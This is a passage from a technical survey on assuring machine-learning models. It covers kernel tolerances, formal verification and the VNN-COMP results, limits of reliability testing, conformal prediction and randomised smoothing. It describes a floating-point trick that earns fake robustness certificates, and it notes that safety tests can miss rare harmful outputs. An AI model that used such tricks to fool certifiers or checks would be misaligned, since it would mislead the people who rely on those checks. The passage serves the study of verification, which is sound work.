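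The correction makes little difference to the program intended for the aircraft. In 32-bit arithmetic on an embedded PowerPC processor, the largest difference over 4,288 test samples was 7 × 10⁻⁷, thousands of times smaller than either margin. Requiring bit-identical results would have gained almost nothing here. The correction matters more for the smaller number formats, which Valot and colleagues tested on a server. Half precision differed by up to 0.003, which is well within the published margin but borderline under the corrected one. Integers of 14 and 16 bits pass under both margins, while BF16 and 12-bit integers, which differed by about 0.02, fail under both. The other case study, a network that estimates mechanical loads, also passed easily in 32 bits on the embedded processor.

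In each case, the step from the margin to the accuracy is proved, at least with the corrected formula, but the claim that the program stays within the margin rests on test samples. Valot and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that later work could prove that the program stays within the margin or bound the probability that it doesn't. Where the gap is several thousandfold, the samples are fairly strong evidence, although a rare input that caused an overflow could still push the program outside the margin. For half precision they are weak evidence, since one slightly worse input would do the same.

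### Faults smaller than the tolerance

Any tolerance that allows for rounding errors also lets through mistakes of the same size. *Racer* (2026), which describes a tool for finding bugs in GPU kernels, includes a study of 82 bugs in 23 software libraries. Some of the bugs were wrong formulas whose results were close enough to the right ones to pass the tests.

Tolerances that engineers pick by hand are particularly unreliable. *MKEvolve* (2026) reports that, for an attention kernel, a tolerance of 0.001 rejected every correct output and one of 0.01 missed two of five deliberate bugs. Checking each operation separately, as TAO does, worked better. Tightening the tolerance solves only part of the problem. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that a standard test with a tolerance of 0.01 accepted 2,472 of 2,638 AI-written kernels, of which 1,487 failed a stricter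 set of checks. With a tighter tolerance, 1,263 faulty kernels still passed. Many of the faults were unrelated to tolerance, since 958 of the 1,487 kernels failed a check that doesn't use one.

Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, shows that in some cases no tolerance can separate correct kernels from faulty ones. In the INT8 language models Chen studied, the integer sums are exact, but two correct kernels may still round differently when they scale the sums back to BF16. The smallest tolerance that accepts this legitimate difference is one step between neighbouring BF16 numbers. Chen then planted five faults in the scaling, such as cutting digits off instead of rounding. None moved a result by more than one step, and four of the five passed every check. Passing such a test therefore shows that two kernels stay within one step of each other, but not that both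 are correct.

Chen removes the legitimate differences between correct kernels by making every scale a power of two. Multiplying by such a scale changes only the exponent, so no rounding takes place until the final conversion, all correct kernels must give the same bits, and the test can require equality. After Chen requantised a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way, two kernels agreed exactly in all 196 layers, compared with 8 before. They also produced identical text for all eight test prompts at each of three model sizes, where previously none had matched. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, changed by between −0.28 and +0.48 per cent. Eight prompts on one type of GPU is a small test, but the argument about powers of two is arithmetic and holds on any hardware, as long as the numbers stay within the format's normal range.

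## The case for proving properties of the network

Exact repetition and tolerances both compare one run with another, so a bad model can pass either test as easily as a good one. Formal verification researchers instead study the trained network as a fixed mathematical function. An engineer who can state a property of that function can try to prove it for every input in a region, even one with too many inputs to test.

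### The verification problem

The standard problem is to show that, for every input x in a region D, the output f(x) of a network f lies in a set S of acceptable outputs. In Hoare's terms, D is the precondition and S the postcondition. In practice, a verifier, the program that attempts the proof, searches for a counterexample, which is an input in D whose output lies outside S. If it finds one, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If it shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

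A common property is robustness around a single input. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines a network as δ-locally robust at x if it gives the same label to every input whose components each differ from x's by at most δ. For an image with 8-bit colours and δ = 1/255, each colour value can stay the same or move up or down by one step. A small image with 3,072 colour values has up to 3³⁰⁷² such inputs, a number with 1,466 digits.

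Katz and colleagues' main example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified avionics, and they explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right or strong right. One property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. Here D is a box of distances, angles and speeds, and S is the set of outputs in which "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

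Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. These tests can't rule out a wrong advisory, because distances and speeds vary continuously and a fault may lie between two tested values.

### Bounding a small network by hand

Most verifiers work by calculating limits on the network's output. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. It computes z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU) to each and adds the results. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0, so the output is y = max(0, z₁) + max(0, z₂). The engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 2.5.

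Interval bound propagation carries a lowest and a highest value through the network one step at a time. To get the highest value of a sum, it takes the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative one. The highest value of z₂ is therefore 1 − (−1) = 2 and the lowest is −1 − 1 = −2. The limits for z₁ are the same. After the ReLUs, both values lie between 0 and 2, so y lies between 0 and 4. Since 4 is more than 2.5, the method has not proved the property.

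The true maximum is only 2. The first ReLU outputs 2 only if x₂ is 1, and the second only if x₂ is −1, so they can't both output 2 at once. The interval method loses this connection because it keeps a separate range for each number. In a deep network, every layer starts from the previous layer's loose ranges, so the final range can become too wide to be useful.

Linear relaxation keeps the connection by writing each bound as a formula in the inputs. A ReLU is not a straight line, so the method encloses it between two lines. For z between −2 and 2, the upper line is z/2 + 1, which joins the ReLU's values at the two ends. (If z runs from l below zero to u above it, the line is u(z − l)/(u − l).) Adding the two upper lines gives

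y ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which the intervals could not express. The bound has dropped from 4 to 3, still above 2.5.

The remaining slack comes from the upper lines, which are too high in the middle. At z = 0, the line gives 1 and the ReLU gives 0. Branch-and-bound removes this slack by splitting the problem into cases in which a ReLU's behaviour is known.

- If z₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0. Then y is the second ReLU's output alone, which is at most 2, and this case is finished.
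- If z₁ ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs z₁ itself. Relaxing only the second gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can still reach 3, so the verifier splits again. If z₂ ≥ 0, then y = 2x₁, and if z₂ ≤ 0, then y = x₁ + x₂. Neither exceeds 2.

In every case y is at most 2, so the property holds. If the engineer had asked for y ≤ 1.5 instead, the search would have found a counterexample such as x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where y is 2.

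All three methods are sound, meaning every property they report as proved holds, at least in the exact arithmetic they assume. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. Intervals and linear relaxation alone are not complete, because their bounds can be too wide to give either. Branch-and-bound is complete for ReLU networks if it can split on every ReLU, because fixing each ReLU's case makes the network linear, and standard methods can then solve the problem exactly.

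### Why exact verification is hard

Proving a property of a network with n ReLUs may require checking up to 2ⁿ cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so the maximum is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) points out that the ReLUs cause all of this growth, since the rest of such a network is linear.

A better algorithm probably can't avoid the growth in every case. Katz and colleagues showed that finding a counterexample is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance of any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. They proved this result by translating 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and solving it means choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause holds.

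Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not c" is 1 − c. One ReLU can then evaluate the clause:

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

If all three parts are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the clause scores 0. Otherwise, the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause scores 1. The network adds up the scores of all n clauses, and the total can reach n only if some choice satisfies every clause. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the total always stays below n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

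The translation must also rule out inputs such as 0.5. The published condition mistakenly allows this one, because it only requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), for a small ε, to lie between 0 and ε, and at x = 0.5 the sum is 0. Requiring max(0, x − ½) + max(0, ½ − x) to equal ½ corrects the error, since only 0 and 1 satisfy it. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) fixes a gap in the other half of the proof, which assumed without argument that a counterexample never needs impractically long numbers. It also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, however many other nodes the network has.

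NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and real networks are often easier. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, extends a standard method for linear constraints and splits on a ReLU only when other repairs keep failing. It also tightens the bounds, and a ReLU whose input is certain to be positive, or certain to be negative, needs no split. Splitting on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to determine the rest. Reluplex took just under eight hours to prove one of the two "directly ahead" properties for all 42 networks tested. It took more than four and a half days to prove another property, about distant and slow intruders, for 41 networks, and ran out of time on four more.

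Proof time also depends on the size of the region. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex proved robustness in 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 and in about four hours with δ = 0.1.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools, which the organisers ran on rented machines of equal cost. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for running out of time, and it lost 150 points for a wrong result. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right.

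α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won. It combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on a GPU. The lower line under a ReLU may have any slope from 0 to 1, and the program adjusts the slopes to get the tightest final bound. It solved 3,164 instances (93.8 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182, and gave one wrong result. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108 solved and none wrong.

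Results on ACAS Xu show that the methods have improved a lot. Three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, including a property on which Reluplex timed out in 2017.

The tools gave 1,135 wrong results. Agate, an early prototype, accounted for 955 of them, and its developer attributes its poor results partly to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. Of the other 180, NeuralSAT gave 94 and nnenum 58, although both are established verifiers. These figures include missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. One entrant, SobolBox, is not designed to be sound. It samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs and reports the property as proved if it finds no violation. Another, NNV, can fall back on a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

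The count may also miss false proofs. When tools disagree, the organisers run the supposed counterexample, with a small allowance for rounding, and if it fails, they accept the proof. A false proof is therefore penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of 200 problems about small vision transformers, α,β-CROWN proved 123, while ACT received credit for all 200. ACT finished tenth overall and gave ten wrong results on other benchmarks. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. It is impossible to tell from the score alone whether ACT's result is a real advance or a bug. In the long term, the organisers want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, which would settle such cases.

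### Scale compared with 2025 and with language models

In the previous year's competition, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or 95.4 per cent, with no wrong results, according to the tables of Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The lower share in 2026 does not mean that the tool got worse. The main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, and several of the additions were hard ones that had been in a side track. Benchmarks that appeared in both years allow a fairer comparison:

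| Networks | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN, 2025 | Solved by α,β-CROWN, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

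Some benchmarks draw new instances each year, so a year-to-year difference of one or two instances means little. The CIFAR-100 result looks like real progress, but the transformer results have hardly changed.

The largest network, VGG-16, had 138 million parameters in both years, but parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify, because they contain operations such as softmax, which straight lines bound less tightly than they bound a ReLU. Their designers had already simplified them to two or three layers, and they label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly.

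Current language models are transformers too, but much larger. Qwen3-235B, the model in the Feynman test, has 235 billion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as VGG-16 and about three million times as many as the vision transformers. Even the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the serving tests is nearly 60 times the size of VGG-16.

The competition's one text benchmark avoids this problem by verifying only a small network that runs after the language model. The language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the small network, which has about 4,000 parameters, sorts these lists into two classes, for instance to detect whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. For each sentence, D is the smallest box that contains the numbers for a set of rewordings. The two leading tools solved all 1,080 instances and found the property false in 662 of them. Even a successful proof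 would not cover a rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

Models for microcontrollers are closer to what verifiers can handle. An ACAS Xu network has 13,000 parameters and would fit on many such chips. The competition results suggest that engineers can expect definite answers about simple ReLU networks of that size with only a few inputs.

### What the properties leave out

Even if all of these proofs are correct, they may not guarantee much. A robustness proof covers only the region around one known picture. If the network mislabels that picture, the proof only means that every other picture in the region gets the same wrong label. The regions are also small. One benchmark covers movements of an indoor robot's camera on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. A new photograph will almost certainly lie outside every checked region. Katz and colleagues defined a global version of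 robustness, which compares two copies of the network on any pair of nearby inputs, but they could prove it only for small networks.

Making a network more robust also makes it less accurate. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, and Ladner and colleagues list results for some of the best. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, one such network labelled 83.5 per cent of the test pictures correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the pictures, a verifier could prove that the label was correct and stable under changes of up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures for a network of the same design were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

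As with the pedestrian detector, "classifies correctly" can't serve as the specification S, and a faster verifier would not change that. Robustness can be proved because it only requires the label to stay the same when the input changes slightly.

Defenders of verification have a good reply for control tasks, where the inputs are physical quantities. "The intruder is near and approaching from the left" is a condition on distances and angles, which the ACAS Xu network receives directly, and "advise strong right" is a condition on its output. Reluplex proved that property for the network concerned. Such properties also cover much larger input regions than the neighbourhood of one picture. One benchmark in the 2026 competition tests whether a controller keeps a system within its safety limits from every state in a bounded range. α,β-CROWN proved six of its twelve instances and refuted the other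 six. It also solved 68 of 69 instances in a benchmark that tests whether a network planning the flows in a power grid keeps within the limits on lines and generators.

Writing the right property still takes care. One ACAS Xu property stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the specification turned out to be wrong. The behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. Another counterexample exposed a real disagreement with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The ten properties also don't prove that the aircraft never collide. Katz and colleagues leave that for future work, since it also depends on how both aircraft move. The controller benchmark does include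 the motion, but only as a mathematical model, so its proofs apply to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate.

A network that works from camera images receives pixels instead of physical quantities such as position. Some researchers bring those quantities back as inputs by training a second network to generate the image that the camera would take from a given position. For an aircraft steering itself along a taxiway, they join this generator to the controller and verify the two as one network, whose inputs are the distance from the centre line, the heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier α,β-CROWN solved all 60 instances of this kind, proving the property in 59 and finding a counterexample in the other. The proofs cover every image that the generator produces from inputs within the chosen ranges, but a real camera may take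 images that the generator would never produce.

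## The case for statistical guarantees

Engineers who take a statistical approach run the model on a random sample of images from a real camera, instead of an image generator, and count the failures. They might then guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model fails on at most 1 per cent of the camera's images.

Supporters of statistical guarantees treat a model's behaviour as a distribution, because the inputs vary unpredictably and a language model also draws its output at random. They think a failure rate describes such behaviour better than a statement about every run. The approach also works despite the missing specification, since someone only has to judge the sampled outputs, for instance by checking whether each photograph shows a pedestrian.

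### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a model fails on a randomly chosen input with probability p. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long series of passes is unlikely if p is large, so a tester can rule out every value of p for which that chance is below 5 per cent. The largest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

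p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, a tester who runs n tests without a failure can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. That bound is about 1 per cent after 300 tests and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. The 95 per cent confidence means that a model with a higher failure rate would pass all n tests less than 5 per cent of the time. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

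The rule applies only if the tests are independent and resemble actual use. Three thousand consecutive frames from one drive are not 3,000 independent tests, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Tests on photographs from one phone are weak evidence of how the model will perform on photographs from another phone that processes images differently. Retraining produces a new program, so the count of tests starts again from zero after every update.

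### One failure in a billion hours

The most often quoted requirement for airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend this figure as reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

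If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt). Setting this to 0.05 gives λt ≈ 3. For λ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, the test must run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. A thousand copies running in parallel would need about 340 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that testing cannot establish such low failure rates. Their target was even stricter, a one in a billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. They also examined two ways to shorten the test and found that neither works.

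One approach is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug is rarer than the last, and finding the 23rd would take hundreds of thousands of years.

The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But engineers would have to show that the failures are independent. In a well-known experiment with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. With more reliable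 programs, tests may not reveal the problem. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of the three fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably produce no joint failure. An engineer who took this as evidence of independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with a different argument. They calculate that, for an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and has watched it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability of another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent, and the chance of another 9,000 only 10 per cent. The observer must watch a billion hours without failure before the chance of another billion reaches 50 per cent. A good record with earlier products adds little confidence. If a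 company's last eight projects all met the requirement, a similar formula gives the next one a 90 per cent chance of meeting it.

Almost twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reviewed how the debate had developed. Computers had become fast and cheap enough to simulate far more operation than before. A thousand computers, each running a simulation at a thousand times normal speed, would complete three billion hours of simulated operation in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, but point out that confidence then depends on whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results are trustworthy. For a pedestrian detector, the simulator would also have to produce realistic images, and the detector might still fail on real images in ways it never did in simulation.

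Some engineers reject failure probabilities for design faults. Others justify certifying software on the basis of good development practice by citing the impossibility of testing. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between two sets of practices means judging which leads to fewer accidents, which is a question about probability. They also say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can do, and they deny having set the fixed limits of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand that are often attributed to them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 similarly recommends statistical testing while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

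Littlewood and Strigini suggest that for some programs it makes more sense to estimate the probability that they contain no faults. This may suit a small program with a proof, but a learned model almost certainly makes some errors.

These limits hardly matter for many learned models, because their failures are common. The classifier in Cidon and colleagues' phone experiment mislabelled more than a third of the photographs, and a few hundred labelled pictures are enough to measure a rate like that. Its developers would have more use for a method that makes the output safe to rely on even though the model is often wrong.

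### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction does this by returning a set of labels instead of a single one. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate α, such as 0.1. The method then ensures that the set contains the true label with a probability of at least 1 − α, however good or bad the model is. This probability is the coverage. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

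1. The developer sets aside m labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. For each example, the developer computes a score that is high when the model's output fits the true label badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the true label.
3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than m, the threshold is infinite.
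4. For a new input, the device computes the score that each possible label would have if it were the true one, and returns every label whose score is at most q.

Suppose the developer of Darvishi's gesture recogniser has 19 such examples and wants 90 per cent coverage. Then k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.96, the device returns every gesture whose probability is at least 0.04. For Darvishi's example reading, it returns left-right (0.9143) and circle (0.0581), since idle and up-down are below 0.04. With only eight examples, k would be 9, so the threshold would be infinite and the device would return all four gestures every time.

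The guarantee rests on exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. Independent random draws from the same source satisfy this condition. Under exchangeability, the new example's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the 18 smallest is 18/20, or 90 per cent. The argument assumes nothing about the model, but a poor model has a high threshold and therefore returns large sets.

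The 90 per cent is an average over all inputs. Suppose nine in ten readings come from right-handed users, whose sets contain the true gesture 95 per cent of the time. If left-handed users' sets contain it only 45 per cent of the time, the average is still 90 per cent. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026) warns that a compressed model may meet a 90 per cent target overall while failing for a rare or high-cost group. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), which studies edge models, describes a variant that adjusts the threshold to each input to reduce this problem.

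Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested whether a limit on the average error rate holds when the mix of question types changes. They used a related method that lets a language model decline questions it is unsure about, with a target of at most 10 per cent errors among the questions it answers. With one threshold for all questions, errors exceeded the target in up to 47 per cent of trials after the mix changed. Separate thresholds for groups and subgroups eliminated these violations for two of three models on one benchmark, but the share of questions those two models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

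Salem and colleagues ran 500 trials and note that a true violation rate of up to about 0.6 per cent would be consistent with observing no violations. This figure matches the rule of three (3/500 = 0.006). But the trials repeatedly resampled the same pool of questions, so the bound may not hold for new kinds of question.

### Calibrating in one setting and deploying in another

Even with the same inputs, exchangeability can fail if the model runs differently after calibration. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested this with eight small language models on tasks with a fixed list of answers. They used twelve settings, combining three number formats (16-bit floating point, 8-bit integers and a 4-bit format) with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. They then deployed each model in the 4-bit format at temperature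 0.5, using the threshold from each setting in turn. The table shows the average coverage over the eight models, for a target of 90 per cent.

| Task | Threshold from the same setting | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting encyclopaedia entries) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
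| MobileActions (choosing a phone function) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

In the earlier three-token example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the third token's probability from 9.0 to 1.6 per cent. If the tokens were three possible answers, the third answer's score would rise from 0.910 to 0.984. If calibration at temperature 1 gave a threshold of 0.95, the set would include the third answer at temperature 1 but exclude it at 0.5. At 0.5, the set would therefore miss the true answer whenever the third answer is the true one.

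Edge developers may worry more about the number format, since they often calibrate a model on a server and then ship it in a smaller format. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that changing either the format or the temperature is enough to reduce coverage. But in the experiments they cite, they fixed only the deployed format or temperature, while the calibration format and temperature both still varied, so the results don't show how much changing the format alone reduces coverage. All the models also ran on the same workstation GPU, so the study did not measure differences between devices.

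The simplest repair is to recalibrate in the setting where the model will run. *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (2026) proves that recomputing the threshold from compressed scores keeps the full guarantee, and that keeping the old threshold reduces coverage by a bounded amount. A developer who doesn't know the final setting can calculate a threshold for each candidate setting and use the highest. In Doula and Mühlhäuser's tests, this brought coverage back to about 90 per cent or more for all eight models on MMLU-Pro.

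But even with the right threshold, the sets on MMLU-Pro were of little practical use, because they contained about seven answers on average and most questions offer ten. On MobileActions, the sets contained about one answer each, so the same guarantee was much more informative.

A change in the inputs can do even more damage. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports on five models that predict chronic kidney disease. On test patients from the original dataset, four of the five met the target of producing prediction sets that contain the true answer 90 per cent of the time. On patients from another dataset, the sets contained it only 21 to 25 per cent of the time, which is worse than choosing between the two possible answers at random.

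A different phone camera also changes the inputs, so a threshold from one phone may not work on another. The direct remedy is to label new examples from each phone, which takes time. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes giving more weight to the calibration examples that most resemble the new inputs, and reports better coverage than the standard method on exam questions from other subjects. *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference* (2025) uses a large cloud model's predictions to calibrate a small edge model before deployment. Its guarantee concerns agreement with the cloud model, which may be wrong.

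### Robustness certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing is a statistical counterpart to the robustness proofs that verifiers produce. It turns an existing classifier into a smoothed one. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the original network on them and returns the most frequent label.

Suppose the network gives label A to noisy copies of a picture with a probability of at least p, where p is more than one half. A theorem from 2019 states that the smoothed classifier then returns A for every picture within a distance

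r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and the distance is the square root of the sum of all squared changes in colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so engineers estimate it from samples. They typically use 100,000 noisy copies and a lower bound on p that has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the calculation behind the rule of three, with 0.001 in place of 0.05, gives an upper limit of 6.9/100,000 on the rate of other labels. The bound on p is then about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.9 for σ = 0.5.

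Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so the number of ReLUs doesn't matter. But the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so an edge device has to run the network on many noisy copies of every image, and few edge devices have the time or energy to do that.

The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) constructs a classifier that receives a false certificate. The classifier takes a single number x and returns 1 if (x − a) + a equals x, where a = 210/255, and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic, it would always return 1.

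In floating-point arithmetic, the equation almost always holds if the computer produced x by adding noise to a, because that addition has already rounded away the digits that the test would otherwise lose. When the computer adds the noise to 0 instead, the equation holds only 46 per cent of the time. The smoothed classifier therefore returns 1 at the point 0.82 and 0 at the point 0. Yet Voráček and Hein obtained a certificate from 100,000 samples for the label 1 everywhere within 1.26 of 0.82, a range that includes 0.

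They extended the trick to image classifiers. One such classifier received a certified radius of 3.8, although changes totalling less than 0.09 in distance were enough to alter its label. They warn that a dishonest company could use the trick to obtain fake certificates on a known test set. For the ordinary classifiers they tested, the standard certificates barely differed from sound ones. The main danger therefore seems to be deliberate fraud, though a few tests cannot rule out accidental errors.

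Their repair draws each noisy colour value directly as a whole number, using random integers and probabilities calculated to very high precision, instead of adding floating-point noise to the picture. When the computer reused the same noise for every picture, certifying a small picture took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. The share of pictures certified at any given radius changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. For the single-number classifier, the certified radius fell to 0.6, which no longer reaches 0.

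In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found rounding errors in certificates that don't depend on sampling. The computed radius was sometimes slightly too large, and some inputs just inside it received a different label. Under the easier of two definitions of success, their attack worked in up to 15 per cent of cases on a network that reads handwritten digits. They propose interval arithmetic that rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is not a reliable fix, because the error depends on the model and the data.

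### Repeatable runs and repeated sampling

Some researchers think that trying to make every run identical conflicts with measuring distributions. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) disagree with Thinking Machines and argue that "deterministic inference kills". In their view, a language model is a probability distribution over texts, and a single fixed answer to each prompt hides both what the model can do and how it can fail. They would give a stable distribution of outputs and a stable meaning priority over bit-for-bit identical outputs.

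In one experiment, Joshi and colleagues gave 17 models four tasks from GLUE, an older set of language tests, using the original questions and three sets of rewritten ones that should have the same answers. Each model answered once deterministically, by greedy choice, and also produced ten random samples at temperature 0.7, with the most frequent label counted as its answer. They then divided the average accuracy on the rewritten questions by the accuracy on the originals. For Claude, this ratio was between 0.79 and 0.82 with greedy choice and between 0.85 and 0.91 with ten samples. The ratio was also higher with ten samples for most of the other models.

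The experiment compares one answer with a vote among ten, so it doesn't show that repeatable execution does harm. A deterministic server can also draw ten random samples by using ten different seeds, and if the tester sends the same seeds again, it returns the same samples and the same vote. Qin and colleagues' definition of determinism allows this because it treats the seed as part of the request. Joshi and colleagues criticise greedy choice and the habit of judging a model by one answer. They separate deliberate sampling from numerical noise, and they accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging and regression tests.

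Their argument is more convincing for safety tests, because greedy decoding may never produce a rare but dangerous answer. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 1 per cent of the time, ten samples will miss it in 90 per cent of tests. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Numerical noise is a poor substitute for those samples, because it follows no known distribution. With fixed seeds on a deterministic server, the developer can rerun the same 300 samples after changing the model.

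## The case for guaranteeing the system around the model

A test might show that a pedestrian detector misses at most 1 per cent of pedestrians, but a car that brakes only when the detector reports someone would still be dangerous. Many safety engineers therefore assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and try to guarantee the system around it instead. They add simpler parts that they can verify by ordinary means, and design them to minimise the harm from a wrong output.

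Guaranteeing the system around the model doesn't require the missing specification of what counts as a pedestrian, because whether "the car can still stop before the nearest obstacle" depends on a few physical quantities.

### A monitor and a fallback

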